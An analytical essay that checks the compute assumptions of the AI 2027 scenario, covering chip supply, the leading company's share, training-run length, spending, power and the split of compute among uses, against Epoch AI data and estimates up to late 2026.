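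The nine-month figure comes from newer growth rates. Epoch AI uses 3-fold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware, and leaves out budgets on the grounds that developers can add chips during a run. As continuous rates these are 1.10 and 0.30, so

1 / (1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months

with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend they reach the limit around May 2027, though the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

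Agent-0 and Agent-1 are within the limit. Agent-2's twelve-month run is longer than the central estimate but well within its interval. Exceeding the estimate also makes little difference. By the same formula, with better algorithms counted as extra compute, a year-long run achieves 94% of what the best run would, compared with more than 99% for an eight-month run and only 67% for a three-month run. So the argument gives little reason to think Agent-2 trains for too long, but it doesn't explain why real runs are so much shorter.

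*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which a student wrote in a 2023 mentorship programme run with Epoch AI, suggests that developers do not make this calculation. In a dataset of 95 runs, the longest took six months. The average run used chips that were two and a half years old, and developers with shorter runs did not have better chips. One reason is that new chips arrive every year or two, so waiting a few months usually gains nothing. Another is that a company can reuse its chips after the run, whereas the formula charges their whole cost to one model.

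In a later comment on that post, an Epoch AI researcher conceded that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected a limit of about a year to hold, and noted that recent large runs often take up to 90 days. This is the more serious objection for Agent-2, because OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, which gives it good reason not to wait a year for its next model.

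### The same chips under other assumptions

The table below keeps Dean's chips for each model and changes only the conversion factors.

| Training time, utilisation, precision | Agent-0 (FLOP) | Agent-1 (FLOP) | Agent-2 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's period, 30%, 16-bit | 1.5 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^28 |
| Dean's period, 20%, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| Dean's period, 40%, 16-bit | 2.0 × 10^27 | 5.5 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^28 |
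| Dean's period, 30%, 8-bit | 3.0 × 10^27 | 8.2 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^28 |
| 3 months, 30%, 16-bit | 5.7 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 4.5 × 10^27 |
| 3 months, 40%, 8-bit | 1.5 × 10^27 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 |

Run length has the largest effect. If OpenBrain trained each model for three months, it would be about one model behind the scenario, with Agent-1 a little larger than the published Agent-0 and Agent-2 a little larger than the published Agent-1. Waiting until the end of the period, when the fleet is larger, would add little compute. Dean estimates that training uses about 2.1 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, only 10% more than the average over Agent-2's year.

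The conversion factors allow a wide range of training-run sizes. Agent-2's 1.9 million H100-equivalents perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 20% utilisation and 16-bit precision, and sixteen times as much, 4.8 × 10^28, in twelve months at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision. Few people would defend either extreme as the most likely case, but each of these durations, utilisation rates and precisions appears in a published estimate.

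The last row follows Nesov, who assumes three months of pretraining at 40% utilisation and 8 bits. For Agent-0 and Agent-1 his assumptions give exactly the same totals as Dean's, because the shorter run offsets the higher utilisation and the doubled count:

3 months × 0.40 × 2 = 8 months × 0.30

Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest model of 2026, less than a third of Agent-1's figure. The difference comes entirely from the number of chips. Nesov assumes that a company pretrains that model on about 200,000 H100s, while Dean assumes 648,000 H100-equivalents for Agent-1.

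### One run or all of a company's training

The two forecasters' chip counts differ so much partly because Nesov estimates a single pretraining run, while Dean takes all the compute the leading company uses for training during a period, including post-training, and assigns it to one model.

The table's training periods for Agent-0, Agent-1 and Agent-2 cover 28 of the 30 months from October 2024 to March 2027, with a one-month gap before each new model. No company is likely to keep nearly all its training chips on one model at a time for two and a half years, so the table is closer to a budget than to a schedule of runs. In the scenario's notes, the AI Futures Project says it expects OpenBrain to release models more often than every eight months but leaves out the intermediate ones for brevity. AI 2027 adds that "finishes training" has become a bit of a misnomer, because the company keeps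 updating its models.

Dean's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 give an idea of how much the pooling adds. They imply 1.2 million chip-months of training over the year. The big pretraining run used 400,000 of them, and reinforcement learning used another 250,000, with an average of 100,000 H100s running for two and a half months. Together they account for just over half the total. Measured in operations, the pretraining run was less than a third of all the training his budget implies. If OpenBrain had divided its compute the same way, Agent-1's pretraining run would have used about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

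Whether a company could use all this compute in one pretraining run also depends on its network. Dean therefore based his estimate of OpenAI's largest run of 2024 on a single cluster, though he expected developers to find ways to spread such runs over two or three sites. The formula has no such limit and counts an H100-equivalent the same wherever it is.

Pooling is reasonable if a company pretrains one large model and then improves it for a long time. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) notes that outsiders believe GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are continuations of a single base model. If so, most of the post-training between May 2024 and late 2025 went into one line of models, much as Agent-3 and Agent-4 build on Agent-2. Pooling is less reasonable if the company also trains models it never releases, which Denain and Wu list among the costs of research and development.

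A company's training budget can grow on schedule even if its largest run does not grow. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project found that compute was mostly growing at the pace of its scenario, except possibly for the largest single run. Its best guess was that no company had trained a model with more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but it stressed that this was very uncertain.

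## Chip supply and the leading company's share of it

Dean uses separate models to forecast the first two factors of his formula, the world's stock of AI chips and the leading company's share of it. Since he published his forecast in April 2025, Epoch AI has released databases of chip sales, owners and users, so readers can now compare most of his steps with figures that run into late 2026.

### Dean's model of chip production

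Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The rate is the product of a gain in chip efficiency and a gain in chip output:

1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25

Efficiency here means computing speed per unit area of silicon. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin, coming three years after the H100, to be six times as fast at 16-bit precision. Rubin would also contain 2.4 times as much silicon, so speed per unit area would grow by a factor of 6 / 2.4 = 2.5, or about 1.35 per year. Dividing by area avoids counting the extra silicon twice, because Dean's second factor already measures the area of silicon that chipmakers turn into AI chips.

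Dean considers what could limit that area. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, prints them on silicon wafers. AI chips used at most 3% of its most advanced wafers in 2023, and Dean calculates that they would need no more than about 40% in 2027 even if output doubled every year. The tighter limits are advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Dean expects capacity for both to double each year. He then divides by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, which leaves an annual growth factor of about 1.65.

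| Dean's forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the average chip (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Silicon, in H100-sized chips | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Chips produced (H100e) | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| World stock at year end (H100e) | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Spending on AI data centres | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |
| Power for AI data centres | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

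Dean projects that efficiency will rise slightly faster than the trend in 2027 because he assumes AI systems will by then help design specialised chips. He expects wafer supply to limit chip output after 2027, cutting its growth from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With efficiency still rising 1.35-fold, compute production would then grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

### Delivered chips and working chips

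Dean adds up the chips produced each year and drops those more than about four years old. He includes chips that are waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also counts delivered chips whether or not they are running yet, so the two totals are comparable.

Fewer chips are working than have been delivered, because installation takes time. CoreWeave, a cloud company, disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install its hardware, though by late 2025 the delay had shrunk to weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been delivered worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were working if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two.

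The precision used to compare chips makes little difference to these totals. Dean converts chips by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed at 8 bits. Both methods give the same result for the H100 and Blackwell chips. They differ for Rubin, but Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026. Epoch AI's total also includes about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the total, from chips less than a quarter as fast as an H100, which Dean leaves out.

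### More chips than forecast

Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 5.3 million H100-equivalents delivered in 2024, close to Dean's 5 million. Their totals for the end of the year differ more, at 6.9 million and 8.5 million respectively, because Dean assumes a larger stock of older chips. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other makers. By March 2025, the totals were closer, at 9.6 million for Epoch AI and 10 million for Dean.

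Makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, nearly two-thirds of them from Nvidia, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. That brings the year's total to about 14 million, above Dean's figure of 11 million.

Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales were 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, so they would total about 33 million in 2026 at this rate. The total delivered would pass 40 million around September 2026 and reach about 53 million by the end of the year, a third more than Dean's forecast of 40 million. If installation takes a quarter, about 42 million would be working by then, close to his forecast. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports similar growth in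 total computing capacity, 2.6-fold in a year.

These figures for 2026 are extrapolations. Growth may be slowing, but the signs that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention in *The Epoch Brief* are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Google's supply, at least, has surged. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips (TPUs), doubled its shipments within one quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is more than twice what Google received in the last quarter of 2025.

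Dean's figure of 100 million for the end of 2027 looks modest. If the total is 53 million at the end of 2026, makers would have to deliver 47 million more in 2027, only 1.4 times their 2026 output.

### More silicon, less efficiency

The additional chips in 2025 came from more silicon. Blackwell chips supplied nearly 90% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the first nine months of the year. Dean estimates that Blackwell is 1.25 times as efficient per unit area as the H100. Excluding the H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, the company's average chip was about 1.22 times as efficient as the H100 by the same measure, matching Dean's forecast.

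If other makers' chips improved at the same pace, 14 million H100-equivalents took about 11.5 million H100-sized pieces of silicon, about twice as many as in 2024. Dean forecast 9 million. Silicon output thus grew at the rate he expected for packaging and memory before he allowed for harder manufacturing.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes the supply of high-bandwidth memory as heavily constrained, with all three major suppliers effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the suppliers. Micron, another supplier, estimates the high-bandwidth memory market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, though higher prices may account for part of that growth.

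Wafer supply was less of a constraint. Epoch AI estimates that 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers were available for 2025 chips. Dean assumes that each wafer yields about 28 working H100-sized chips, so AI chips would have used about 12% of the available wafers.

Dean forecast that the average chip in 2026 would be 1.64 times as efficient as the H100, but Nvidia was still selling Blackwells, which were 1.25 times as efficient. His forecast was optimistic even by his own schedule, because he expected Rubin to enter mass production only in late 2026. To deliver as many H100-equivalents as he forecast, Nvidia would have had to use about 30% more silicon than he assumed.

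### Dean's model of who uses the chips

Dean distinguishes between the owners of chips and their users. Microsoft, for example, owns chips that OpenAI rents. He treats OpenAI as the leading company in his calculation and starts from its 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, about 5% of his estimate of the world stock. By the end of 2027, he expects the largest two or three companies to have 15–20% each, or 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents.

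His reasoning is mostly economic. Developers' revenues from AI reach tens of billions of dollars, which leads Microsoft and Amazon to build for OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Smaller cloud companies and customers outside the United States lose ground. The leader's share therefore rises about 1.5-fold a year, and its compute grows at

2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times a year

Three years of this growth turn 460,000 H100-equivalents into about 18 million.

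The leading company's share cannot keep growing this fast for long, because a 20% share rising 1.5-fold a year would reach 100% in four years. Epoch AI illustrates the same limit with two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, the leaders can grow no faster than the world's chip production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. AI 2027 ends its detailed compute forecast before this problem arises.

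### What OpenAI and its rivals had

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had a total power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to estimate the number of chips from power capacity. Because OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia hardware on long contracts, the method assumes the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia sold a few months earlier. It then divides the added power by the power each type of chip needs, including its server and other equipment.

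The method gives 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the later figure. Much of the uncertainty is about whether the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other losses in the building. If they do, the estimate falls to just over a million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill, which doesn't depend on this question, gives 1.64 million.

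Dean's estimate of 460,000 for 2024 was a little high, but within the intervals of both calculations. For the months around the end of 2025, he projected 9% of 18 million, or 1.6 million, which was close to the outcome. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at that time at 10–15% of the world's working chips, whereas Dean's 9% is a share of all chips produced. OpenAI's share of the 20 million chips delivered was also about 9%.

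These figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those chips might raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, but OpenAI doesn't control them and couldn't use them for training.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. DeepMind's interval extends to 2.5 million, so it may have had more than OpenAI. Together with OpenAI, these developers used about 6 million, or 30% of the chips delivered. In Dean's forecast, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta alone use more than half of the world's chips for advanced AI by the end of 2027.

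His forecast for xAI was the least accurate. He took Elon Musk's announced spending of about $30 billion at face value and projected that xAI would add 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to the 200,000 it already had. Its total at the end of the year was less than half of that. In 2026 it agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

His projection for Google may also be too high. He expects Google to devote 90% of its chips to advanced AI by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used slightly less than half of them at the end of 2025, because about half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, a rival laboratory.

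### Spending

Dean expects the leader's spending on compute to grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year, more slowly than its compute, because chips get cheaper. In his breakdown of compute use, spending is $12.5 billion in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026, but in his financial projections it is $16 billion and $40 billion.

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, about 2.4 times as much. It has committed about $50 billion for 2026, which is three times the 2025 figure and higher than both of Dean's figures.

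The extra money may not have bought extra chips. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, which cost about $18,000 each for the year. At that price, $50 billion pays for an average of 2.8 million in 2026. If the price falls in line with the usual 30% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, the money pays for 3.6 million. Dean projects 4 million. Prices may not have fallen that much, since Epoch AI found that the hourly rent for the same chip rose by about 30% in early 2026 as supply tightened.

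Power forecasts imply a similar number of chips. Outside analysts expected OpenAI to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If it filled the added capacity with Blackwells, it would have 5.4 to 6.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects roughly 7 million, and Dean's quarterly figures give about 6 million at that date.

Anthropic has grown even faster than OpenAI. It spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. It then reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was on course to spend $6 billion in the second, a rate of $24 billion a year. Its revenue was also ahead of Dean's forecast. He expected the leading company to be bringing in $50 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Dean said that his "leading AI company" could be any of the top one to three, and Anthropic's revenue has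 made it a candidate.

Most of the money for new data centres comes from the large cloud companies. Dean listed the plans that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had announced for 2025, which totalled $320 billion, 42% more than they had spent in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the big cloud companies' capital spending rose by about 70% in 2025, and they announced similar growth for 2026. Dean expected total capital spending on AI to be $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but it was already approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026.

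Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth at 70% a year would therefore depend increasingly on borrowing or on investors, a risk that Dean's forecast does not model.

### Power

Dean calculates power from the number of chips and their energy use, so power never limits growth in his model. He expects the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts in December 2027 and AI data centres worldwide to use about 60. Of those 60 gigawatts, 50 would be used in the United States, around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity.

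OpenAI's plans fit the first figure. Internally, it forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts and all its new chips were Blackwells, it would have about 14 million H100-equivalents, just below Dean's range of 15 to 20 million. Rubin chips would raise the total.

Dean's estimate of power per chip was too low. He assumed 750 watts per H100-equivalent in 2025 for the whole data centre, but OpenAI's fleet needed about 1,100 watts for the computing equipment alone. Some of the gap comes from the H100 itself, which Dean puts at 1,000 watts and Epoch AI at about 1,450.

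The error matters more for the world total. The chips delivered by September 2025, most of which were running by the end of the year, have a combined rated power of about 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which gives about 22 gigawatts, compared with Dean's 15. At Blackwell's energy use, 100 million H100-equivalents would need more than 80 gigawatts for their computing equipment, so Dean's 62 gigawatts for 2027 depends on Rubin being much more efficient.

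Electricity could become a tighter limit than Dean allows for. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes a November 2026 report in which the International Energy Agency says power production and distribution are barely keeping up with new AI data centres. The agency counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. It expects the sector's power demand to double by 2030, whereas Dean forecasts a doubling in 2027 alone.

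### Forecast and outcome

Spending and silicon supply exceeded Dean's forecast, but chips were less efficient per unit area and per watt than he predicted. OpenAI's fleet was close to what he expected. The table counts delivered chips unless otherwise noted, and the figures for the end of 2026 are extrapolations.

| Input | Dean's forecast | Outcome or latest estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
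| World stock, March 2025 (H100e) | 10M | 9.6M | On pace |
| Chips produced in 2025 (H100e) | 11M | About 14M | Ahead |
| World stock, end of 2025 (H100e) | 18M | About 20M (12–16M working) | Slightly ahead |
| World stock, end of 2026 (H100e) | 40M | About 53M (42M working) | Ahead |
| Efficiency per unit area, 2025 (H100 = 1) | 1.22 | About 1.22 (Nvidia, without H20) | On pace |
| Efficiency per unit area, 2026 (H100 = 1) | 1.64 | About 1.25 (Nvidia, before Rubin) | Behind |
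| Leader's fleet, end of 2025 (H100e) | 1.6M | 1.74M | On pace |
| Leader's share, end of 2025 | 9% | 9% (10–15% of working chips) | On pace |
| Leader's average fleet, 2026 (H100e) | 4M | 2.8–3.8M | Slightly behind |
| Leader's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5–16B | $16.3B | On pace |
| Leader's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40B | About $50B | Ahead |
| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600B | Approaching $1T a year | Ahead |
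| Power per H100e, 2025 | 750 W | About 1,100 W (OpenAI, without cooling) | Behind |
| World power for AI, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 22 GW | Above forecast |
| Leader's power, end of 2027 | 10 GW | "Low double-digit" GW planned | On pace |

### The leader's chips during each training run

The size of a training run depends more on the average fleet during training than on the total at the end of a year. Multiplying Dean's estimate of the chip stock by his estimate of OpenBrain's share gives OpenBrain 600,000 H100-equivalents during Agent-0's training, 1.6 million during Agent-1's and 5.3 million during Agent-2's. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily between the dated estimates, it averaged about 460,000 in the first of these periods and 1.4 million in the second. For the third, which runs until March 2027, continued growth of three- to fourfold a year would give 4.3 to 5.3 million.

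OpenAI's average fleet was 23% smaller than Dean's figure in the first period and 13% smaller in the second, and may match it in the third. These gaps are no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. If the largest real training runs turn out several times smaller than those in AI 2027, the leading company's chip supply can explain only a small part of the difference.

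## How much of a company's compute goes into training

OpenAI had nearly as many chips in 2025 as Dean forecast, so the size of its training runs depended mainly on how it divided them among uses. Dean assumes that the leading company uses 40% of its compute for training until the end of 2026. He considers his forecasts of chip supply and company shares uncertain but informed, while he calls his breakdown of compute by use "a best guess not an informed forecast". That breakdown also depends heavily on the rapid progress described in AI 2027.

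### The budget in AI 2027

Dean divides the company's compute among six uses: training runs, synthetic data, experiments, research automation, serving customers, and monitoring. Synthetic data is text that existing models generate for training new ones. Experiments test new methods, usually on a smaller scale than a full training run. Research automation means running AI agents for the company's own researchers. In monitoring, models that use less compute check what the main models produce.

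| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Pretraining, as a share of training | 60% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| Post-training, as a share of training | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Research automation | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
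| Customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average fleet (H100e) | 250,000 | 1M | 4M | 7M | 15M |

Training's share of the company's compute halves by the end of 2027, but total compute grows so fast that the amount used for training still rises, from 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 3 million. Pretraining falls from 640,000 H100-equivalents to 150,000 as the company keeps improving its large 2026 model. Post-training uses nearly all the rest of the training compute.

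Dean gives an example of how OpenAI could have used a fifth of its 2024 compute on synthetic data. GPT-4.5, then code-named Orion, generates 5 trillion tokens. The smaller GPT-4o generates 500 trillion, and a grading step keeps one in sixteen of those. This leaves OpenAI with about 35 trillion usable tokens, more than twice as many as Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B.

Compute for experiments grows fastest, from about 10,000 H100s in 2024 to more than 5 million H100-equivalents in late 2027. By then AI agents do most of the research work and produce more ideas than the company has chips to test. Dean limits research automation to 6% of compute because more agents would only add to the untested ideas. Customers get a smaller share because OpenBrain delays the release of its best models, which are more valuable to it as researchers. Compute for customers still grows from about 75,000 H100s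 to 2 million H100-equivalents.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

The best check on this budget comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to press reports, they put OpenAI's compute spending that year at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for running models for users. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, an accounting charge that spreads the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts 2024 spending on research compute at $2 billion and total compute spending at $6.8 billion, of which $5 billion went to research and development.

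Training was 44% of OpenAI's total, compared with Dean's guess of 40%, and running models for users was 26%, compared with his guess of 33%. These figures seem to support his budget, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguished training from research. Epoch AI therefore combined the two and estimated separately how much went into the models that OpenAI released.

The estimate covers models released between April 2024 and March 2025, because models usually come out some months after training. It includes the cost of each model's final run, which produced the released version, and excludes earlier test runs. For GPT-4.5, by far the largest, it assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $400 million. The final runs together cost about $500 million, or 10% of research and development spending and 7% of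 all compute spending.

The estimate is uncertain because the investor documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024 and the two-year accounting period is a guess. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, its research and development total would be $7 billion, and the final runs would be an even smaller share. The figures also leave out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

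Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, provided a further check when they went public in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research and development compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Final runs were a small part of the total at both companies and at OpenAI, even though MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did, and companies that are catching up should need fewer experiments because they can copy methods that have worked elsewhere.

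Denain and Wu warn that final runs' share of spending can differ from their share of operations. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, because experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs used chips three times as efficiently as everything else, they would account for a quarter of the operations with a tenth of the spending. The difference matters little for Dean's formula, which starts with a share of the company's chips and applies utilisation afterwards. The money spent on rented chips is a good measure of that share.

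OpenBrain would train much smaller models if it divided its chips as OpenAI did in 2024. With 7% of its chips in final runs instead of 40%, Agent-1 would use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^27, even if the company released no other model in those eight months. A fleet growing 3.4-fold a year, as Dean projects, would take about 17 months to make up the difference. Dean's training category is broader than final runs, since it includes abandoned runs and unreleased models, but AI 2027 counts all of that compute toward one model.

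### Customers took more than forecast

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development in 2025. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on serving that year, or 54% of its $16.3 billion cloud bill. Free users accounted for 40–50% of the serving cost.

| Share of compute | OpenAI 2024, forecast | OpenAI 2024, estimate | OpenAI 2025, forecast | OpenAI 2025, estimate | Anthropic 2025, estimate |
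|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 33% | 26% | 30% | 50–54% | 40% |
| Research and development | 65% | 74% | 68% | 46–50% | 60% |
| Final runs of released models | – | 7% | – | – | – |

The Anthropic figures come from projections the company made near the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts the $4.1 billion that Anthropic expected to spend on training as research and development compute. It calculates the $2.7 billion for serving from Anthropic's revenue and profit margin.

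Dean underestimated how much OpenAI would spend on compute to serve its users. He assumed about 34 cents per dollar of revenue, and the actual figure was about 67 cents. Free users explain much of the difference, because OpenAI pays to serve them and earns little from them directly. Dean's forecasts of OpenAI's total compute spending and revenue were close. He expected $14 billion in revenue in 2025, and OpenAI earned $13.1 billion.

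The same problem affects his forecast for 2026, in which 28% of compute goes to serving customers. That would be $14 billion of the $50 billion OpenAI has committed. At the 2025 ratio of compute to revenue, it would support sales of about $21 billion, roughly the annual rate OpenAI had already reached by the end of 2025. To keep serving at 28% of compute while its revenue grew, OpenAI would need much cheaper serving or higher prices.

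Serving did become more compute-efficient. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand appears to be growing faster still, according to *The Epoch Brief* of June 2026. When customers want more tokens than a company can supply, each chip it uses for a larger training run reduces its revenue immediately, while the benefit of the larger model is uncertain and comes months later.

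### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Earlier GPT generations each used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that OpenAI had a way to improve models with less compute and too little time to apply it to a large model.

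Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024 they found reinforcement-learning methods that teach a model to reason at length before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. At the earlier hundred-to-one ratio, tripling post-training compute raises the total by only about 2%, while tripling pretraining compute nearly triples it.

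In an Epoch AI example with approximate costs, a developer using the older methods spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the newer methods, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance after $20 million of pretraining, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. With this saving, OpenAI could add more post-training and still use less compute than it had for GPT-4.5.

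Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself would presumably have produced an even better model, but OpenAI probably lacked the time and experimental compute to do so. A large model generates each attempt in reinforcement learning more slowly and at a higher cost. Developers also need many trial runs to find settings that work, and each run costs more on a large model. They need good tasks and reliable graders too, which take time to design. OpenAI probably didn't have enough tasks to use GPT-4.5's level of compute on a smaller model.

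OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model soon. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at programming, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may originally have intended GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. Several months of new pretraining, followed by post-training, would have delayed the release further. This explanation is an outsider's inference, since OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but it fits what the company did.

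Epoch AI did not expect the decline to last. By one estimate, developers could increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Tripling post-training from there would double the total, so further scaling would require much more compute overall. Epoch AI therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than either GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. It was uncertain because good pretraining text and reinforcement-learning tasks might run short, and because the totals depend on whether a small model's count includes the compute for a larger model that generated its training data.

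OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

Dean foresaw the shift to post-training. Reflection's Beam, a much smaller model from 2026, fits his compute budget, since reinforcement learning took about half or more of its training compute. But Dean also expected companies to keep scaling up pretraining through 2026, whereas OpenAI was able to make a better model in 2025 without doing so.

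Pretraining has remained important to OpenAI since then. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping to find key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Models too large to serve

The memory of the available servers also limits how large a model is worth training. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read from memory the model's active weights and a cache of intermediate results for each conversation. The speed of this reading usually limits how fast the model answers, so Dean measures serving capacity by how fast chips can read memory.

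His guess for a model of Agent-2's size is 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes when stored in 4 bits each. The weights alone would fill 26 B200 chips, which have 192 gigabytes of memory each. A standard server has eight chips, so the operator would have to spread the model over at least four servers, which then exchange intermediate results for every token over links much slower than those inside a server. Nvidia's racks of 72 linked Blackwell chips have almost 14 terabytes of memory, enough for the model and its caches, but an operator needs a whole rack to run even one copy.

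Mixture-of-experts models need even more memory for a given amount of training compute, because the servers must hold the inactive parameters too. Beam, for example, has 22 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token.

Dean calculates the trade-off between speed and cost for a hypothetical chip of 2027 that OpenBrain designs for serving. It has 17.8 terabytes of memory and reads 720 terabytes a second. If each chip holds one copy of the 10-trillion-parameter model and handles 440 conversations at once, it must read 16 terabytes for each step, 5 of weights and 11 of caches. That gives each conversation

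720 / 16 = 45 tokens per second

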